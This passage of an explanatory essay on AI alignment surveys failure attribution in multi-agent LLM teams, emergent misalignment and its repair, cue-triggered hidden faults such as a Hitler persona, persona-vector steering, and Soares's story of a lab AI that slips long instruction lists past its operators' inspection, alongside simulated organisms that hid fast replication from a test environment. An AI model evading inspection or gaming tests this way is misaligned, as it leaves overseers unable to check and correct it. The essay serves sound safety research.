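Here "own" is what a component contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably, and γ was negative for 52 of them. These 52 components oppose the core's signal even in the intact model. If "own" is 1 and γ is −3, for example, a component contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is zero. Its contribution rises only because the signal it opposed is gone, though the rise can look like the component is compensating for the core.

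This account is simpler than one that assumes a hidden backup, and straight lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at other strengths. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so other components may behave differently. They also tested narrow tasks, while Rushing and Nanda found that compensation was most erratic on ordinary text.

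Overlap and compensation could both make a goal hard to trace to particular parts. The maze-solving network tracked the cheese in eleven channels and apparently elsewhere too, so someone who silenced one channel at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

### Which agent caused the failure?

Teams of language-model agents ought to be easier to diagnose, because the agents write to one another in ordinary language, on a blackboard or in direct messages. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* using Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 teams that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and the rest of the failures came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed.

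Three experts labelled each failure with its decisive error, a mistake by one agent at one step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several such mistakes, they chose the earliest. The labelling took 84 hours, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find which agent made the mistake and at which step. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives the accuracy of each method, averaged over tests in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original question.

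| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, assembled teams | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log worked best for identifying the responsible agent, but in the assembled teams it found the step less often than guessing did. On the longest logs, the three methods almost never found the step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar gap for GPT-4o, which named the right agent in 59.77 per cent of the Magentic-One failures, often for the wrong reason, and the right step in only 6.90 per cent.

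The methods did better at finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One. A developer could therefore learn which agent to improve first without knowing what went wrong in any particular run.

The idea of a decisive error has the same weakness as single ablations. Suppose two agents make independent mistakes, and either is enough to ruin the answer. Correcting one leaves the other in place, so neither is decisive. If the answer goes wrong only when both mistakes occur, correcting either would save it, and the rule counts the earlier one as decisive.

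*DCFA* (2026) extends the definition to cases where no single correction is enough, by attributing the failure to the error whose correction would reduce it most. This helps when an answer can be partly right. If it can only be right or wrong, correcting just one of the two independent mistakes doesn't reduce the failure, so the definition still gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Better judges and doubtful labels

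Accuracy at finding the step that caused a failure improved in 2026. In *DeFA* (2026), even the plain step-by-step method found between 22.3 and 27.2 per cent of the labelled steps in Who&When. Two papers from October each reported the best results so far. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows errors from step to step, then checks whether correcting a suspected step would have made the run succeed. It beat the previous best by 3.45 percentage points on Magentic-One and 4.40 on the assembled teams.

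*ReCast* (2026) trains a model to represent the steps of a run in a way that makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. It had the best results on TraceElephant, a newer collection, where it found the exact step in 35.69 per cent of failures by assembled teams and 27.04 per cent of those by Magentic-One. For the assembled teams, the right step was among its top five candidates in 78.04 per cent of cases, which could save a developer much reading. On another collection, AFTraj-2K, it found the exact step 84.05 per cent of the time, so a result from one collection is a poor guide to how well such methods work in general.

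Early mistakes are especially hard to find. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, judges found the decisive step in 52 per cent of Magentic-One failures when that step came in the last third of the run, but in only 8 per cent when it came in the first third. The judges may be mistaking a late symptom for the cause.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. DeFA notes that some failures in Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, have several acceptable answers. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models that judged the same failures disagreed about the causes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can score well by guessing the position in a run where the labelled step usually falls, and recommends reporting only the improvement over such guesses.

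*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) says there is little room left to improve attribution on Who&When Pro for agents that work alone. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from having several agents, although single-agent runs may also be simpler.

### Failures of organization

Some failures may not be traceable to a single part. Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified failures by what went wrong rather than by which agent was responsible. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), their taxonomy organizes 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists examples such as disobeying the task's instructions, withholding information from another agent and approving a wrong answer.

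Some of these failure types point to one agent, but others describe a relation between agents, such as acting on different interpretations of the same task. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better language models would not prevent all these failures, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly organized group (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). The list also reflects the teams they studied, whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that several types, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own private context, and that other types arise only under that arrangement.

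Later work links particular failures to the way a group coordinates. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that had to settle on a probability. In one case, agents criticized one another's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident estimate without checking that earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper suggests that designers may be able to predict such failures from the arrangement alone, but it bases this on only a few cases.

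### A preference that no agent starts with

A group can also develop a preference that its members don't show when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), groups of 24 agents played a naming game. In each round, two agents chosen at random each picked a name from a list without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but its instructions didn't mention a group.

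The groups nevertheless agreed on a single name. When the only names were Q and M, agents with no memory chose them about equally often, so one might expect each to win half the time. The table shows how often M won in 40 runs with each model.

| Model | Agents choosing M first | Runs that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
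| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the differences in first choices was statistically significant. The results for the three Llama models are far too lopsided to be due to chance. The evidence for Claude is weaker, because 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

Ashery and colleagues traced how the bias developed in Llama 3.1. After one round, an agent that had matched its partner almost always kept the name it had chosen, and an agent that had failed to match almost always switched to its partner's. This pattern favoured neither name, and M's share was still close to half (48.7 per cent).

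The difference appeared in the third round, among agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q chose M 84.8 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, M's share rose to 56.3 per cent. Agents that chose M were then more likely to meet others that did, so they matched more often and kept using it.

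The agents were therefore unbiased only in their first choice. Each one already tended to treat certain histories differently, and the game produced those histories. A tester could have found this tendency in a single agent by giving it made-up histories, as the researchers did, but would have had to know which ones to try.

Searching for one responsible agent would have been useless, because the others would presumably still have settled on M if any one had been removed. Since the agents are identical, Shapley values would give each of them 1/24 of the credit. That split is fair, but it wouldn't help explain the outcome.

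### Does the group have a goal?

The pull towards M shows both of McShea's signs of goal-directedness, plasticity and persistence. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents reached M from a mixed start, and they switched to it on their own even when every agent had started on Q. Once a group had settled on M, 10 of the 24 agents had to say Q every time to overturn the choice. Ashery and colleagues compare M to the bottom of a basin towards which the group's behaviour flows, so the group may be no more goal-directed than Babcock and McShea's ball in a bowl.

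Barandiaran and Rama's account would probably not count the pull towards M as a goal, because nothing goes wrong if the group misses it. Two agents who both say Q earn as much as two who both say M. Each agent's instructions contain the goal of earning points, and agreement serves that goal. The group's behaviour is therefore more plausibly directed at agreement than at M, even though no agent is trying to make the whole group agree.

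Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests testing this by making a match on Q worth more points than a match on M. If the group moved to Q, its preference for M would look like a side effect of seeking points. If it stayed with M and earned less, the group would be competently maintaining an outcome that served neither its members' stated goal nor anyone else's. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal payoffs in later research.

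## Can a trained system be corrected when its goal has no known location?

No single agent in the naming game held the group's preference for M, but a designer could still have tried to change that preference by adjusting the payoffs. Similarly, developers of a trained network can look for the part that sets its aim and change that part, or try to correct the network without knowing where its aim is.

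### Pointing the search at a new target

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, set out the most direct plan for finding and changing the part of a trained system that holds its goal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). The plan assumes that a capable AI has learned an internal concept for whatever people want it to aim at, such as what its user intends, and that it has a general-purpose search process, which can look for ways to reach any target. Developers would find both and make the concept the target of the search. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search". People could give the robot Alfred a new destination because Gat had built a place for one, and Wentworth hopes that training will produce such a place by itself.

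The first assumption rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will arrive at many of the same concepts because of how the world is structured. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon wipe out any useful information about single molecules, so any observer has to predict the gas from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. It is much less clear that "what the user intends" is such a concept. *The pointer resolution problem* warns that an AI's concepts for the things people care about may exist but be very fuzzy. Wentworth's year-end update, *The Plan* (2025), still has retargeting as its last step, but calls the question of how networks represent such concepts "wide open".

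The second assumption drew objections in the comments on Wentworth's post. Suppose someone wanted to replace the chess program Stockfish's goal of winning with one about its number of pawns. They could redirect its search, but the shortcuts that make the search fast were built for winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. A network trained under pressure to save computation may be specialized in the same way.

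Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings, not the goal. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a useful estimate for any destination. He also pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. For example, one man's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. But Wentworth thinks most people spend little time searching like this and "mostly just operate out of cache", and that a person whose search was fixed on one target would be quite unlike a normal human.

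Even if the plan worked, someone would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth concedes that aiming a superintelligent system at a slightly wrong target would be disastrous.

### What if there are many small tendencies?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory describes a network that Wentworth's plan would not suit. Udell's overview, *Shard Theory* (2022), explains it with the example of a baby who happens to get a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers a built-in reward, which strengthens whatever his brain was just doing, including its response to a red disc in the middle of his view. The next time he sees a red disc, he is more likely to reach for it. If crying brings lollipops closer, crying becomes part of the same routine.

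A shard is a learned computation that steers behaviour when particular cues are present. Reward strengthens every response that helped even a little, so shard theory predicts that a trained network will have many shards. These can work against each other. For example, someone with a drinking problem may avoid bars to keep cues from activating the shard for alcohol, then binge when a drink appears.

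A network like this may have no single search process to retarget. Developers would then have to change many shards, and they could easily miss one whose cues never came up in their tests. Editing the maze-solving network's cheese channels, for instance, left its attraction to the corner in place.

Wentworth answers that an AI without a general search process might not be very dangerous. Carlsmith's example of humans, who seek power despite being partly messy, is a reason not to rely on this. Udell suggests that if some of a network's shards favour what people value, they may bargain with the others for it, so even a partial repair would be worth having. But Udell also admits that the research on shard theory has yet to be done and, since such attempts usually fail, is "probably not going to pan out".

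### Bad code and good data

Emergent misalignment is a useful test case for correcting a network without finding its goal. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. When the requests asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, training on the same answers caused almost no broad misalignment.

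The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least by the usual tests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it again. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same amount of training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

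The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from another domain mainly stops the fault from spreading to other subjects, while good data from the same domain does more to undo the original training. On a wider set of questions, some kinds of misbehaviour were still slightly more common than normal after 180 training steps.

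*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers one explanation for why training on health advice can repair damage done by training on code. Narrow training may work when it restores an ability that the harmful training damaged. All three harmful datasets in the study made models worse at self-recognition, and training on self-recognition realigned the models in every case. Training on a second skill helped only with the two datasets that had damaged that skill.

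### Faults that return with a cue

A model can pass the usual tests after a repair and still be misaligned in other contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment, first with ordinary questions and then with questions that resembled the harmful training data.

One method mixes good data into the harmful data, and another trains the model on good data afterwards. A third, called inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the harmful examples that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected, so that the model is less likely to generalize from it. In one experiment, training on the harmful data gave GPT-4.1 a hidden tendency to answer as Hitler when a question asked for a certain format. The inoculating instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

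| Training | Cue in the test | Rate without the cue | Rate with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% good recipes (GPT-4o) | "Bored on a fishing trip" instead of "on a road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat (GPT-4o) | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples (GPT-4o) | Instruction to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
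| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Question framed as class material | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Hitler data with an inoculating instruction (GPT-4.1) | The inoculating instruction | At most 1% in seven of ten models | Near 100% |

The last row shows how often the model named itself as Hitler, and the other rows show how often its answers were misaligned. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time. For this question, inoculation therefore replaced a moderate fault with a stronger one that only appeared with the right cue.

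Good data worked much better when used after the harmful data than when mixed in with it. But the 10,000 examples didn't remove the fault completely. The retrained model still gave some misaligned answers, mostly to two of the eight questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none under the same instruction.

If shard theory is right, we should expect results like these, because good data can only change the tendencies that are active during the repair. But the results don't prove the theory, since a network with a single store for its goal could also have learned to load different goals in different contexts.

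### How long does a repair last?

A quick repair may depend on accidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

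Repeated corrective training doesn't simply return a model to its earlier state. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful and corrective training. The most effective correction reused the harmful dataset with the good and bad answers swapped. Even then, both harmful and corrective training had less effect each round, until the model settled into a stable state. A general dataset of human preferences was much less effective. It reduced the model's unsafety score from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, but in later rounds the score stayed at about 0.77 regardless of further training.

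Harmless training can also undo part of a repair, though the loss is easy to overestimate. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) examined models trained to stop following certain cues in their prompts. After 125 more steps of training on ordinary instructions, the Gemma models had lost 19 to 45 per cent of the improvement, depending on the method. But the same training also made the original, unrepaired model follow cues more often, and subtracting that increase left losses too small to distinguish from chance. On cues that the repair had not covered, however, some repaired models worsened more than the original did.

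### Steering along a direction

Developers can also change a network's activity while it runs, without changing its connections. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to traits such as cruelty or sarcasm.

Anthropic's researchers published a way of finding such directions, called persona vectors, in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It automatically collects the model's activity in two groups of answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't, and then takes the difference between their averages:

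v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

new activity = old activity + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. Suppose the activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) in cruel answers and (1, 1) in kind ones. The vector v would be (2, 0). Setting α to −1 would then change an activity of (2.5, 4) to (0.5, 4), altering only the number that differs between cruel and kind answers.

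Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, found their directions without naming a trait first. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen after harmful fine-tuning, added each one's direction to the original GPT-4o's activity, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

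The most powerful of these features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) got similar results with four open models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time and brought misaligned models back almost to normal.

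The main side effect is incoherent text when the push is too strong. Wang and colleagues therefore limited the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), ten examples are enough to find a usable direction, but directions based on 100 or more can be pushed harder before the text becomes incoherent. Hallucination, deception and power seeking were among the easiest behaviours to steer, while instructions such as starting every sentence with a vowel often failed. Attackers could use the same technique to make a model worse.

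### A location or a handle?

The steering experiments show that changing a direction that controls misalignment affects the network's behaviour, but not that the network stores a goal there. The direction could work like a car's steering wheel, which controls where the car goes without storing the destination.

The toxic persona feature seems to represent a type of speaker rather than a situation to bring about, so it isn't a goal representation. It is more like the hormone levels in the robot Attila, which influenced which behaviours prevailed. It also doesn't control misalignment alone. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its answers less accurate, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

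Nadaf tested more directly whether removing a set of directions removes the fault. A 14-billion-parameter model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activity came from the description. Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code and medicine, and the resulting directions overlapped far more than expected by chance.

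Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. But removing them during fine-tuning also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

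After the harmful training, Nadaf edited the model's weights in three ways, but the tendency towards misalignment survived every edit. In the clearest case, bringing out misalignment took no stronger a push than before the edit, and about 97 per cent of the pattern that carried it had formed again within the directions Nadaf had cleared. In this model, misalignment seems to have to pass through those directions, and something elsewhere in the weights can restore the pattern there. This is one author's work on one model, so other networks may differ.

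### Changing what the tendencies meet

If developers can't remove a tendency, they may be able to arrange the surroundings so that it does no harm. Herbert grips anything between its fingers, which is harmless in a room where only cans fit there. People with a drinking problem do the same when they avoid bars. The GPT-4o model trained on one-fifth insecure code behaved well as long as its instructions didn't resemble a coding task, so a developer could send all coding tasks to a different model.

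This works only if the developer knows which cues to avoid. Dubiński and colleagues found that even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought out the Hitler persona in the inoculated models, apparently because it shares words with the inoculating instruction. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of these models and produced the persona 90 per cent of the time in others, although all had the same training data.

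Developers can also change the task so that the harmful behaviour no longer helps the system. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this option in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) and argues that repairing the parts of a capable AI may not be enough.

### Harm from harmless parts

Soares imagines an AI that designs experiments for a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it not to deceive anyone, and any line of thought that starts to look deceptive gets shut down. The AI notices that long lists of instructions cause long delays. The operators are stopping to inspect the lists, but the AI can't think about that, because thinking about how to avoid inspection is a first step towards deception. It calculates from the pattern of delays that there is a small chance a very long list will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

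The AI tries to work out which instructions cause delays, but its thoughts keep breaking off. A process that monitors its thinking treats this as an ordinary fault and tries a method that has often helped before, translating the problem into an abstract form and solving it there. The laboratory and the operators become points and lines in a diagram. The training against deception doesn't apply to diagrams, so the AI finds a solution: wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. In practice, this gets the long list past the operators.

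No step in this story is deceptive by itself, and each is useful for other problems, so Soares concludes that there is no deceptive part to remove. It is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goals, and a capable AI is good at finding and using such facts. Training it not to look at problems in new ways would severely limit its abilities.

Soares sees two solutions. One is to change the situation so that deception wouldn't help the AI, but this is hard to do. In the story, the operators could hold every list for the same length of time, which would remove the delay that prompted the AI to act. But they might still reject some experiments, so the AI would still gain by avoiding inspection. The other is to make sure that the AI never combines its abilities in this way, which Soares thinks would require a far better understanding of its thinking than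 penalizing deception requires.

Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, objected that people who want honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just penalize it for deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who thought penalties might be enough, and that training for honest reports has a similar problem, since an AI may understand its own reasoning without caring to report it. Xu also asked why a blocked AI would turn to something as elaborate as a diagram rather than a more mundane workaround. Soares called this a fine question but did not answer it.

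One can also object that the story depends on a process that keeps working on an obstacle until it finds a way past. A collection of habits might stop at the obstacle, as Herbert would. Soares's argument therefore applies best to an AI with a general search process, which is also the kind Wentworth's plan requires.

But a blocked behaviour can also return without any planning, through a process such as natural selection. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a reply to Soares, describes an attempt by the computer scientist Charles Ofria in 2000 to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the new organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment and started again once they were released. Selection favoured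 them because fast replication was still an advantage outside the test environment.

The work on emergent misalignment doesn't test Soares's argument, because a model gains nothing by praising Nazis. A test would need a system that can do its task better by some harmful means, such as avoiding inspection. Researchers would train it not to use that method, then let it keep learning alongside a copy that no longer benefits from avoiding inspection. If Soares is right, the first system should start to avoid inspection again by combining steps that are harmless separately, and the copy should not. If both relapsed equally, the effect of the corrective training would have faded. If neither relapsed, that would be encouraging for systems of that ability, but Soares expects the problem to look easy while AIs are weak, so researchers would have to repeat the test with more capable ones.
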